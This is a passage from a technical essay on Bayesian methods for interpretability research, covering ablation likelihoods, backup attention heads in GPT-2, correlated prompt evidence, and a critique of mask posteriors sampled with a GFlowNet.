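Méloux, Portet, Maniu and Peyrard also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour well or lets people control it, even if a second explanation does equally well.

This position is sensible when the explanation has a narrow purpose. Someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's answers can use either pair of units and will never be wrong. But if someone tries to remove the behaviour by deleting the circuit made of units 1 and 2, the network will still compute XOR with the other two. Whether uniqueness matters therefore depends on how people will use the explanation, which they may not know when they choose it.

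Another option is to group equivalent candidates before assigning any probability. The analyst decides which differences matter, merges candidates that differ only in other ways, and gives a prior to each group. For a group G,

p(G|T) ∝ p(G) Σ p(e|G) p(T|e)

The sum runs over the candidates e in the group, and p(e|G) is each one's share of the group's probability. If all the members have the same likelihood, the sum equals that likelihood, however the analyst divides the probability among them. Finding ten more copies of X, each with an idle unit attached, would no longer make X more probable.

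An analyst might divide the seven XOR circuits into three groups: those containing only the first pair, those containing only the second, and the whole layer, which contains both. Equal probabilities for the groups give the whole layer 0.33, compared with 0.14 under the uniform prior and 0.06 under the sparse one. That is an improvement in this case, but the analyst still has to judge which groups are right.

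Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use a more principled definition, in which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They tested it on six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two detect duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva coded each algorithm into a transformer by hand, then made 100 variants of each transformer that use the same algorithm.

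They then calculated a score, congruity, for how hard it is to distinguish two sets of implementations by their internal representations. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The six algorithms are therefore distinguishable, but they fall into two broad families.

The choice between these groupings changes the prior. Sorting gets a probability of 0.67 if the six algorithms are equally probable, and 0.5 if the two families are. Congruity doesn't determine which grouping to use. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that doing without one leads to pathological definitions of equivalence. Their method also compares networks, so an analyst with several explanations of a single network would first have to build a separate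 implementation of each. They don't calculate a posterior, and congruity isn't a probability that two explanations are the same.

A more direct check for circuits is to test whether one can replace another. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with 75 circuits for a copying task in five language models and found that circuits with different connections were functionally interchangeable. They concluded that search methods draw from a class of equivalent circuits, which is a good reason to merge the circuits found before assigning probabilities. They also trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms, and the same tests distinguished the mechanisms. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own alternative circuits and found that they weren't interchangeable. So before choosing a prior, the analyst has to test whether circuits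 that explain the same behaviour belong in one group.

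## Choosing likelihoods: ablating attention heads that back each other up

In language models, removing a component that matters often doesn't damage the behaviour, because other components make up for the missing one. The likelihood for an ablation therefore can't simply be based on the rule that removing an important component causes damage.

The best-known case is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced to 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by the logit difference, the network's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Knocking out all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the name, and the researchers called the eight most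 influential ones backup name movers.

They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred answer, and some late multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score.

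Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text and found that the rest of the model compensated only partially and very irregularly. The same head could be almost fully replaced on one word and hardly at all on another, and sometimes the correct word's score rose after the ablation. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from layer normalisation, which rescales activations. Removing a head usually shrinks the total activation, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

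### Two heads and four hypotheses

An invented example shows how this affects a posterior. An analyst suspects that heads A and B produce some behaviour and lists four hypotheses: only A matters, only B matters, either head suffices, or both are needed. The analyst gives the hypotheses equal priors and again assumes a 5% error rate. The behaviour persists when the analyst ablates either head alone.

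| Hypothesis | Prior | After ablating A | After ablating B as well, separately | After ablating both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Only B matters | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Either suffices | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.9025 | 0.9025 |
| Both are needed | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The last column comes from a run in which the analyst ablates both heads and the behaviour survives. Under all four hypotheses, the behaviour should have failed, so each gives this result a probability of 5%. The four equal likelihoods cancel and the posterior doesn't change. "Either suffices" keeps its 90%, although the experiment has contradicted it. Some third component must be able to produce the behaviour, and none of the four hypotheses includes one.

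These are true posteriors for a made-up case, and none of the studies of backup heads computes a posterior. But GPT-2 produces the same kind of data. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations. An analyst whose hypotheses mentioned only the name movers would be in the position shown in the last column.

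Analysts should report the probability of the data under the whole list of hypotheses alongside the posterior. They normally discard this probability after applying Bayes' rule, but a low value is a warning that the posterior doesn't show. Before the double ablation, the probability that the behaviour would survive was 5% under the four hypotheses together. If it also survived on four more unrelated prompts, the probability of all five results would be about one in 3 million, but the posterior would still be 0.9025.

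The analyst could also add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else is going on", which gives every result a probability of 50%. Suppose it starts at 5%, with the other four hypotheses sharing the rest equally. It is still at 5% after the two single ablations, rises to 34% after the double ablation, and reaches 84% if the double ablation has the same result on a second, unrelated prompt. The 50% is arbitrary, and a catch-all is useless for predicting new experiments, but a rise in its probability is a reason to look for another hypothesis. If the original list had included "a third head also suffices", and all five hypotheses had started out equally probable, its probability would have reached 94% after the first three experiments.

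"Either suffices" also covers two different mechanisms. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains them with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it together, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. Mueller treats backup heads as cases of preemption and wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. Single ablations give the same results under both mechanisms, but an analyst could tell them apart by measuring what B contributes to the output while A is working.

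An unused backup is even harder to distinguish from a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that the two can look identical in every measurement made on one component of the intact network, including its activation and the effect of ablating it. Their method ablates each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It placed a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The ranking depends on removing the right heads first. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below chance. The scores are not probabilities, but the method shows that a likelihood needs to cover experiments that ablate heads in combination.

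### Why the useful experiment looks worthless

Bayesian analysts often choose experiments by expected information gain, the amount by which they expect a result to reduce their uncertainty about the candidates. For an experiment x with possible results y,

EIG(x) = H[Σ p(e) p(y|e, x)] − Σ p(e) H[p(y|e, x)]

The sums run over the candidates. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term is the analyst's total uncertainty about the result, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if they knew which candidate was right.

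Before any data, two of the four hypotheses predict that the behaviour will survive the ablation of A, and two predict that it won't, so the total uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. The 5% error rate accounts for 0.29 bits of this, which leaves an expected information gain of 0.71 bits. All four hypotheses make the same prediction for the double ablation, so the error rate accounts for all 0.29 bits of uncertainty and the expected gain is zero.

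An analyst who followed this rule would never ablate both heads. After the two single ablations, repeating the ablation of A on a new prompt is worth 0.17 bits, while the double ablation is still worth nothing. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) warns more generally that when the model is wrong, an adaptive procedure can get stuck running similar experiments. If the analyst adds the third-head hypothesis, with equal priors for all five, the value of the double ablation after the two single ones rises from zero to 0.71 bits.

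Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, prove a similar result for measurements with Gaussian noise, where a rule that maximises information about a model's parameter never chooses the one experiment that would show the model to be wrong. They therefore test the whole list of models as well as comparing its members. Their method proposes a change to the current class of models and an experiment to show whether the change is needed, and it adopts the change only after the data have rejected the current class. It recovered the exact mechanism in 89.5% of 400 simulated physical systems, compared with 79.5% for the best alternative. In another 200 systems, where the method could not propose the right mechanism, it correctly reported that its options were insufficient in 88% of cases and endorsed a wrong model in 5.5%.

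Nobody has tried this on explanations of neural networks. Other statisticians have changed the score. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) adds a separate measure for experiments likely to reveal that a model has failed, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) proposes planning for the worst case within a set amount of error. Expected information gain remains useful when the list is good. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) uses it to help a simulated agent discover the rule of a small game, but assumes the agent already has a set of possible rules.

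A simple precaution is to reserve some experiments for cases where all the candidates agree, but choosing these at random may not be enough. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full network, then compared how well each still performed. The two should perform similarly if the circuit is complete, and they did when the heads were chosen at random. But when the researchers searched for sets that would make the two diverge, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

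A short list can also make restoring activations look redundant. In this experiment, the analyst runs the model on a corrupted input, where the behaviour is absent, and copies in one component's activation from a normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when either of two components suffices, ablating one has no visible effect but restoring one brings the behaviour back. When both are needed, ablating either one breaks the behaviour and restoring only one does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to whole circuits, where ablating with corrupted activations can't identify every branch of a structure in which either branch suffices, and restoring can't identify every part of a structure in which both are needed.

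Under all four of the analyst's hypotheses, restoring only A is equivalent to ablating only B, because A works and B doesn't in both experiments. A third head would make the experiments differ, because it would work normally in the ablation run but have corrupted inputs in the restoration run. If the two experiments give different results, the list of hypotheses is probably incomplete.

### Four ways to write the likelihood

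So far the likelihood has been based on a yes-or-no outcome with a 5% error rate. This is one of several options, and each requires the analyst to set different quantities.

| Form | Likelihood of n results under e | What the analyst must set |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if e predicted every result, otherwise 0 | a cut-off for "survives" |
| Error rate | εᵏ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k wrong predictions | the cut-off and the error rate ε |
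| Gaussian error | product of terms proportional to exp(−(y − μ)²/2σ²) | the effect μ that e predicts in each experiment, and the spread σ |
| Loss-based | exp(−λnL(e)) | the loss L and the weight λ |

Exact match is too strict for explanations that simplify, but here it ensures that the analyst notices that all four hypotheses fail. After the double ablation, each has a likelihood of zero, so the posterior can't be calculated.

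Including an error rate makes the likelihood less strict, but the result can still depend on the cut-off for saying the behaviour survived. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, ablating the name movers changed the logit difference by 11%. The behaviour survived if it only had to keep half of the original logit difference, but it was damaged if any change above 5% counts. Under the 5% cut-off, the measurement supports the hypothesis that the name movers alone produce the behaviour.

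A Gaussian likelihood uses the size of the effect, so it needs no cut-off. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that ablating the name movers will remove the whole logit difference of 2.57, and another predicts that backups will replace them completely. If we treat the measured change of 0.28 as a drop, the result favours the backup hypothesis by 13 to 1 with σ = 1, and by about 31,000 to 1 with σ = 0.5. The analyst therefore needs evidence for the choice of σ. Rushing and Nanda's results suggest that a single value is not enough, since the spread varied between heads and between words.

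A Gaussian likelihood can also give badly overconfident posteriors when every candidate is wrong. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that a double ablation will leave a logit difference of 0, another predicts 0.3, and the measured value is 2.29. Both predictions are far off, but with σ = 0.25 the posterior odds still shift by about 29,000 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis, because the Gaussian curve falls so steeply far from its centre. A Cauchy distribution with the same scale has much heavier tails and shifts the odds by only 1.3 to 1, so it seems safer if large surprises are possible.

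Measuring effects as quantities also allows better experiments. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied a signal gradually, whereas most researchers delete it. In each of the four language models they studied, which judged whether statements were true, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value for the opposite verdict, and measured how later components responded. Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons.

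Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is opposition that exists all along. A component that was already opposing the signal has less to oppose, and no backup switches on. A full ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that activates at some threshold, but a half-strength ablation can. The straight lines, fitted at three strengths, predicted results at new intermediate strengths with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. If those errors were Gaussian, σ would be about 13% of the range. A half-strength result exactly on the line would then favour the line by about 1,100 to 1 over a switch that had not yet activated.

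One explanation may not fit every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more and other heads gradually stopped suppressing the answer. Blocking only the direct input from the removed heads to the backups didn't trigger the backup response, so that response depends on more than this connection. A hypothesis that predicts the size of an effect has to specify which of these processes it includes.

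The loss-based form comes from generalised Bayesian inference, which replaces the likelihood with a measure of how badly a candidate performs:

p(e|T) ∝ p(e) exp(−λnL(e))

Here L(e) is the candidate's average loss over n experiments, and λ determines how much each experiment counts. The analyst no longer has to pretend that a simplified explanation generated the data. If L were the risk that Méloux and colleagues define, the posterior would describe which explanation probably has the lowest risk.

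The other forms with adjustable errors are special cases. If L is the share of wrong predictions, a 5% error rate corresponds to λ = ln 19, or about 2.9. If L is the mean squared error, a Gaussian corresponds to λ = 1/(2σ²). A more general loss, such as a faithfulness score, does not determine λ. The 5% error rate gave odds of six trillion to one in favor of the algorithm hypothesis that failed on 50 of 1,000 swaps over the one that failed on 60. They fall to about 22,000 to one with λ = 1, and to 2.7 to one with λ = 0.1.

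The analyst can't choose λ by maximizing exp(−λnL), because it is always largest at λ = 0, where the data have no effect on the posterior. One option is to draw fresh sets of prompts and lower λ until the posterior is no more concentrated than its variation between sets justifies. Another is to tune λ on networks with planted mechanisms. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses loss-based posteriors to choose experiments. They did about as well as ordinary posteriors when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong, but the paper's tests didn't involve explanations of neural networks.

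Loss-based inference doesn't solve the problem of the two heads. All four hypotheses have the same loss on the double ablation, so that loss cancels again.

### Two hundred prompts can be ten pieces of evidence

The formulas above multiply the likelihoods of separate results, which is only correct if the results are independent given the candidate. Results from the prompts used in circuit studies are rarely independent. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates by changing the names, places and objects. If a candidate fails on one sentence because of the sentence's word order, it will probably fail on the others from that template.

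Suppose an analyst has 200 prompts, and each favours one circuit over another by a likelihood ratio of 1.1. If the analyst treats the prompts as independent, the combined odds are 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million to one. If the prompts are worth only 10 independent ones, the odds are 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 to one.

Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for this problem. With n prompts in groups of m, and a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the effective number of prompts is

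n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 200 prompts from 10 templates, with 20 prompts each:

| Correlation within a template | Effective prompts | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 190 million to 1 |
| 0.1 | 69 | about 700 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 6 to 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.6 to 1 |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the apparent certainty. The analyst can estimate ρ by computing the log-likelihood ratio for each prompt and comparing how much it varies within and between templates. The correction also gives one principled way to set λ. If L is the average negative log-likelihood, λ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and λ = 10/200 = 0.05 makes 200 prompts count as 10.

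Extra ablation runs on the same prompt don't solve this either. McGrath and colleagues took replacement activations from 15 other prompts because the effect varied a lot from one replacement to another. Averaging over replacements gives a better measurement for that prompt, but the result still covers only one prompt.

Published intervals can have the same weakness. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested whether neurons chosen for a two-step question, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, also affect answers to other two-step questions. With 11 questions there are up to 110 ordered pairs, and each question appears in many of them. The paper states that its confidence intervals don't adjust for this overlap, so they are probably too narrow.

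### When the type of ablation decides the answer

A likelihood for "the behaviour fails when this component is removed" also depends on how the component is removed. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is damage from the replacement value, which can give later components false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least harm, which they find by gradient descent.

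For the median component on the indirect-object task, this optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. The constant contains no information about the particular input, so Li and Janson attribute the other methods' excess damage to spoofing. By that measure, nearly nine-tenths of the effect of a typical zero ablation comes from the inserted zero. Ablation can also understate a head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found a head in the last attention layer of a small model that raised the right word's score, but setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the score further because of the rescaling that followed.

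*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* gives a clear example of different ablations producing different results, in a small language model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions, or with an average, changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the question, so later parts of the network seem to depend on a constant signal from them. The zeroing result alone would have looked like good evidence that the neurons help to recall capitals.

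Two hypotheses can express this. If the neurons hold information about the particular capital, both zero ablation and resampling should do damage. If they supply a constant, only zero ablation should. With equal priors and a 5% error rate, the damage from zero ablation leaves the odds even, and the lack of damage from resampling raises the probability of the constant-signal hypothesis to 95%. An analyst who recorded both results as "ablation" would have one success and one failure, and no way to explain them. In a second experiment in the same paper, on the two-step questions, zero-ablating and resampling another group of neurons did similar damage. The analyst therefore can't assume the two methods will disagree, and has to specify what each hypothesis predicts for each method.

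The type of ablation also affects which of two circuits looks better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the network's, then tested, always with resampling, how well it reproduced the network's performance on new prompts. In pairs made by altering the greater-than circuit, the circuit that did worse on the new prompts had the better faithfulness score 4% of the time when the score used resampling, and 53% of the time when it used zero ablation. Resampling has an advantage in this comparison because the test on new prompts uses it too. Zero ablation did better than mean ablation when the researchers compared the published indirect-object circuit with altered versions. The worse circuit got the better score in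 4% of those pairs with zero ablation and 34% with mean ablation.

The problem remained for circuits found by automated search methods. On four tasks in ordinary language models, the worse circuit scored higher under resampling in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. The losses were usually small, around one or two percentage points of performance. Scoring by the difference in logits or probabilities gave similar error rates.

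Geng and colleagues think the replaced activations are part of the cause, because they give the circuit inputs it would never get in the intact network. They took 100 pairs in which the score had ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts, and restored some of the network's normal activations outside the circuits. For 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets. Without such a correction, an analyst who used this score as the loss in exp(−λnL) would give the worse circuit in those pairs the higher probability, and more prompts of the same kind would raise that probability further.

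## A posterior over ablation masks in a small semantic network

Two attention heads allow only four combinations of ablations, including removing neither, so an analyst can run them all. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, ran all 16,777,216 combinations for 24 units of a small network. They then used Bayes' rule to turn the results into a probability distribution over the combinations. A distribution over ablations is hard to interpret as a statement about how the network works.

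### Sixteen million ways to ablate 24 units

The network comes from cognitive psychology, where researchers use it to study how context changes the way people use knowledge. It was trained on human ratings of 350 animals on 2,896 features. The features fall into 36 classes, such as an animal's category, its behaviour or its outer parts, and each class is one task. Given "elephant" and the category task, the network should output yes for features such as "is an animal" and no for every feature outside that class.

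A layer of 24 units, with values between 0 and 1, represents the task. A later layer combines these with 64 units that represent the animal, and the output layer gives a value for every feature. The 24 units therefore carry the information about which kind of feature to report. Nam and colleagues zero-ablated only these units in 10 separately trained copies of the network.

The training included a "null task", for which all 24 units in this layer are zero and the right answer to every feature is no. Ablating the whole layer to zero therefore reproduces the null task, and ablating part of it may push the network somewhat towards answering no. The damage measured when a unit is ablated can include this push as well as the loss of the unit's information.

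A mask is a list of 24 ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a unit and 0 ablates it. For each mask and task, the researchers ran all 350 animals and scored the answers with

p = √(sensitivity × specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of true features that the network classifies as true, and specificity is the share of false features that it classifies as false. Most features are false for most animals, so a network that classified every feature as false would have high ordinary accuracy, but it scores 0 on the measure used here.

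### From accuracy to odds

Suppose someone picks a mask at random, runs the network on a task, and reports only that one answer was correct. If every mask was equally likely to be picked, Bayes' rule gives

P(mask | task, correct) = p(mask) / Σ p(mask′)

The sum runs over all the masks. This is a true posterior over masks if p is the probability of a correct answer. That interpretation is slightly inexact, because p is the success rate on a mix of true and false features that differs from mask to mask.

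Nam and colleagues found this distribution too flat to be useful. A mask with an accuracy of 0.95 is only 1.9 times as probable as one with an accuracy of 0.50, because one correct answer is weak evidence. They therefore replaced each accuracy with its odds, p/(1 − p), which raises the ratio to 19.

Bayesians normally sharpen a posterior by collecting more data, but the odds don't correspond to any fixed amount of data. The last column below gives the number of independent correct answers that would produce the same ratio under Bayes' rule.

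| Accuracies of two masks | Ratio using accuracy | Ratio using odds | Equivalent number of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.10 | 5 | 9 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 and 0.50 | 1.9 | 19 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 1.04 | 5.2 | 40 |

The odds are better understood as a reward than as a likelihood. They equal the average number of correct answers before the first mistake, which is 19 for an accuracy of 0.95 and 1 for 0.50. If they were the likelihood of some number of correct answers, the last column would be constant. Nam and colleagues labelled the odds "Likelihood" in a version of the paper for a 2025 cognitive science conference, but the odds are not the probability of the event "correct" that appears in the formula. The modified distribution is therefore a stand-in that is calculated exactly and tilted towards accurate masks by a reward the researchers chose. It can also be written as a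 loss-based posterior, with log((1 − p)/p) as the loss.

This choice can change the findings a lot. Suppose ablating one unit always lowers the accuracy from 0.95 to 0.50. The probability that a mask keeps this unit is 0.66 under the plain version and 0.95 under the odds version. With the same experiments, the unit's importance on the paper's 0-to-1 scale is therefore 0.07 under the plain version and 0.71 under the odds version.

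Nam and colleagues justify using the odds instead of plain accuracy partly by the results. They measured how similar two tasks are by how far probability must move to turn one task's mask distribution into the other's. This measure's correlation with the cosine similarity of the tasks' activations was 0.89 with the odds and 0.66 with plain accuracy. They consider cosine similarity a fair benchmark for such a simple network, but they also argue that comparing activations can't separate the units a task needs from those that are merely active. If agreement with cosine similarity helped to justify the odds, it isn't also independent evidence that the resulting distribution is right.

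They also considered a binomial likelihood, which treats all 1,013,600 answers for a mask as independent, but rejected it because a few near-perfect masks would receive all the probability. If the likelihood is the probability of getting every answer right, a mask with 99.00% accuracy has a likelihood more than 10⁴⁴ times that of a mask with 98.99%. The answers are surely correlated, since similar animals share many features, so an analyst could instead use pᵏ, where k is the effective number of independent answers. This would be easier to justify as a likelihood than the odds are.

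The odds also become infinite for a perfect mask. To prevent this, the researchers added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when calculating sensitivity and specificity. A perfect mask then has more weight in a larger task, about 200 with 98 true animal-feature pairs and about 2,000 with 998. Larger tasks could therefore have more concentrated distributions for reasons unrelated to how the network represents them.

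### Importance, backups and shared units

To measure a unit's importance, Nam and colleagues took the probability that a mask keeps the unit and calculated

importance = 1 − H(unit)

where H is the entropy in bits. An irrelevant unit is kept half the time, so its entropy is 1 and its importance is 0. A unit that a task needs is nearly always kept and scores close to 1. So does a unit that interferes with the task, because good masks nearly always remove it.

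A unit's importance had a correlation of 0.66 with its activation, but many highly active units had low importance. Someone who looked only at activations would probably have overestimated the importance of those units.

Importance can also be misleadingly low for units that back each other up. Suppose the accuracy is 0.95 if at least one of two units remains and 0.50 if both are gone. The odds for the four masks are then 19, 19, 19 and 1, and each unit's importance is only 0.07. The full distribution shows the backup, because both units are missing in just 1.7% of masks drawn from it, compared with 12% if they were missing independently.

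Nam and colleagues summarised such dependencies with the entropy drop:

ΔH = 1 − H(mask) / Σ H(unit)

This is zero when the units are independent. The average was 4.62%, so they concluded that the task representations are mostly modular, with little dependence between units. But the measure isn't very sensitive to backups. A single pair like the one above, alongside 22 idle units, gives a drop of 0.7%. Six pairs alongside 12 idle units give 4.5%, if the weights of the pairs multiply, so a layer in which half the units have a perfect backup could produce almost the reported figure.

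Nam and colleagues then asked how well a mask identifies the task it came from. With 36 equally likely tasks, the uncertainty about the task is 5.17 bits before seeing the mask. Knowing the whole mask removed 82.6% of this uncertainty on average, leaving about as much as in a choice between two equally likely tasks. Knowing the mask value for a single unit typically removed about 4.21%. They concluded that the network represents tasks with groups of units, and that individual units contribute to several tasks.

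The mask result supports the first conclusion, although the units needn't interact, since 24 units that each give a little information about the task can together give a lot. The low figure for single units is weaker evidence that tasks share them. If one task depends on a unit and the other 35 don't use it, good masks for those 35 still keep the unit half the time, so learning that a mask keeps it reveals little about the task. By the paper's formula, this unit would remove only 0.3% of the uncertainty about the task, even though it is perfectly specialised.

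The mask distributions also correlated with the order in which the network learned the tasks. Nam and colleagues recorded when each task's accuracy first rose above zero, expecting tasks learned earlier to use more units. The absolute rank correlation with this order was 0.75 for the sum of the unit entropies, 0.71 for the entropy of the whole mask, and 0.57 for the total activation of the task's units. The plain-accuracy version did not recover the order. This suggests that the odds version reflects something about training, but task size might explain part of the correlation. Tasks with more true features may be easier to learn early, and the smoothing can also give them more concentrated distributions.

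Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their abstract measures, such as the entropy drop, are hard to validate. They tested only one kind of network on one dataset, and chose a network with an explicit task layer to try the method on a model they already understood.

### Sampling masks with a GFlowNet

Calculating the exact distributions for all 36 tasks took nearly 100 GPU-hours. Each extra unit doubles the number of masks, so ten more units would raise the total to about 100,000 GPU-hours, or more than 11 years on one GPU.

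To reduce computation, the researchers trained a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a neural network that builds an object in steps and learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. Here the object is a mask and the reward is the odds. The sampler starts with all 24 units intact and at each step either ablates one unit or stops. The mask it has when it stops is the sample.

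The sampler can reach the same mask in many ways. It can ablate a given set of 12 units in 479,001,600 different orders, and the probabilities of these orders must add up to the mask's target probability. GFlowNets handle this problem by treating probability like water flowing through a network of pipes. At each mask, some water drains out in proportion to the mask's reward, and the rest flows on to masks with fewer units.

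Two units are enough to show the calculation. Unit A matters and unit B is idle, so the rewards are 19 for keeping both, 19 for keeping only A, 1 for keeping only B and 1 for keeping neither. The total is 40. If the two routes to the empty mask carry equal flow, the correct step probabilities are:

| Units still kept | Stop | Ablate A | Ablate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.475 | 0.0375 | 0.4875 |
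| A only | 0.974 | 0.026 | – |
| B only | 0.667 | – | 0.333 |
| neither | 1 | – | – |

A sampler that follows this table finishes at the four masks with probabilities 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025, which are in the ratio 19:19:1:1.

The GFlowNet doesn't know the total in advance. It learns the step probabilities by comparing neighbouring masks. For a mask m and a mask m′ with one more unit ablated, a correct sampler satisfies

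R(m) P(ablate | m) / P(stop | m) = R(m′) P(restore | m′) / P(stop | m′)

R is the reward, and R divided by the probability of stopping is the total flow through a mask. For the mask that keeps both units, this flow is 19/0.475 = 40. The left side is the flow from m to m′ calculated from m, and the right side is the same flow calculated from m′. P(restore | m′) comes from an auxiliary model that learns to undo ablations, which the sampler doesn't need after training. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

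The approximation used about 1% of the computing power of the exact calculation. To test it, Nam and colleagues drew 100,000 masks from the GFlowNet for each task in one trained copy of the network and compared them with the true distribution on three measures. They did the same with fresh samples from the true distribution to see how much difference to expect from chance alone. They repeated the evaluation 200 times to get 95% intervals.

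| Measure | GFlowNet average inside the true 95% interval | The two 95% intervals overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 27.8% of tasks | 44.4% of tasks |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| Wasserstein distance | 8.33% | 13.9% |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities of individual masks. The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how many units two masks differ by. On that measure, the GFlowNet's average was inside the true interval for only 3 of the 36 tasks, whereas a perfect sampler should be inside for nearly all of them. The approximation is therefore detectably wrong for most tasks, although with 100,000 samples even a minor error is detectable. The errors are small, and the GFlowNet's curves almost cover the true ones when plotted. The comparison doesn't show how much these errors would change a unit's estimated importance, which would matter more to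 someone using the results.

Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, used a GFlowNet to approximate posteriors over causal graphs with five variables, for which he could check all 29,281 possible graphs. The estimated probabilities of individual links agreed closely with the exact ones, which gives some reason for confidence in the GFlowNet for masks. But Deleu's reward was a prior multiplied by a likelihood, so his GFlowNet approximated a true posterior, while the one for masks approximates the odds-based stand-in. Deleu also warns that rescaling the log reward to make training easier changes the distribution the GFlowNet learns.

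Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, compared GFlowNets with known targets in biochemical design and found that they can keep producing too many low-reward objects even after long training. This error would make the distribution over masks too flat and the important units look less important. Users of larger networks might not notice, because they would have no exact answer to compare with. Nam and colleagues also expect training to become much harder as the number of units grows, since longer sequences of choices make it harder to tell which choice led to a good mask.

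### Would a Markov chain have done as well?

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the usual way to sample from a complicated posterior. A simple version starts with any mask and repeatedly proposes changing one unit. It always accepts a change that raises the reward. If a change lowers the reward, it accepts with probability equal to the new reward divided by the old. Over a long run, the chain visits each mask in proportion to its reward.

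Nam and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding MCMC. Changing one unit can alter performance sharply, dependencies between units can slow the chain down, and MCMC provides no way to predict a mask's reward from the rewards of similar masks. They don't report trying it, and they listed MCMC as a promising direction in their 2025 conference version.

The first two reasons seem weak for this network. A change that lowers the accuracy from 0.95 to 0.50 would be accepted about once in 19 attempts. The researchers' entropy drop suggests that the units depend on each other only slightly. Even the six backup pairs wouldn't trap a chain, because removing one unit from a pair doesn't lower the accuracy. During training, the GFlowNet stored the first 167,772 masks it explored, which is 1% of the total. A chain that tested that many masks would propose about 7,000 changes to each of the 24 units.

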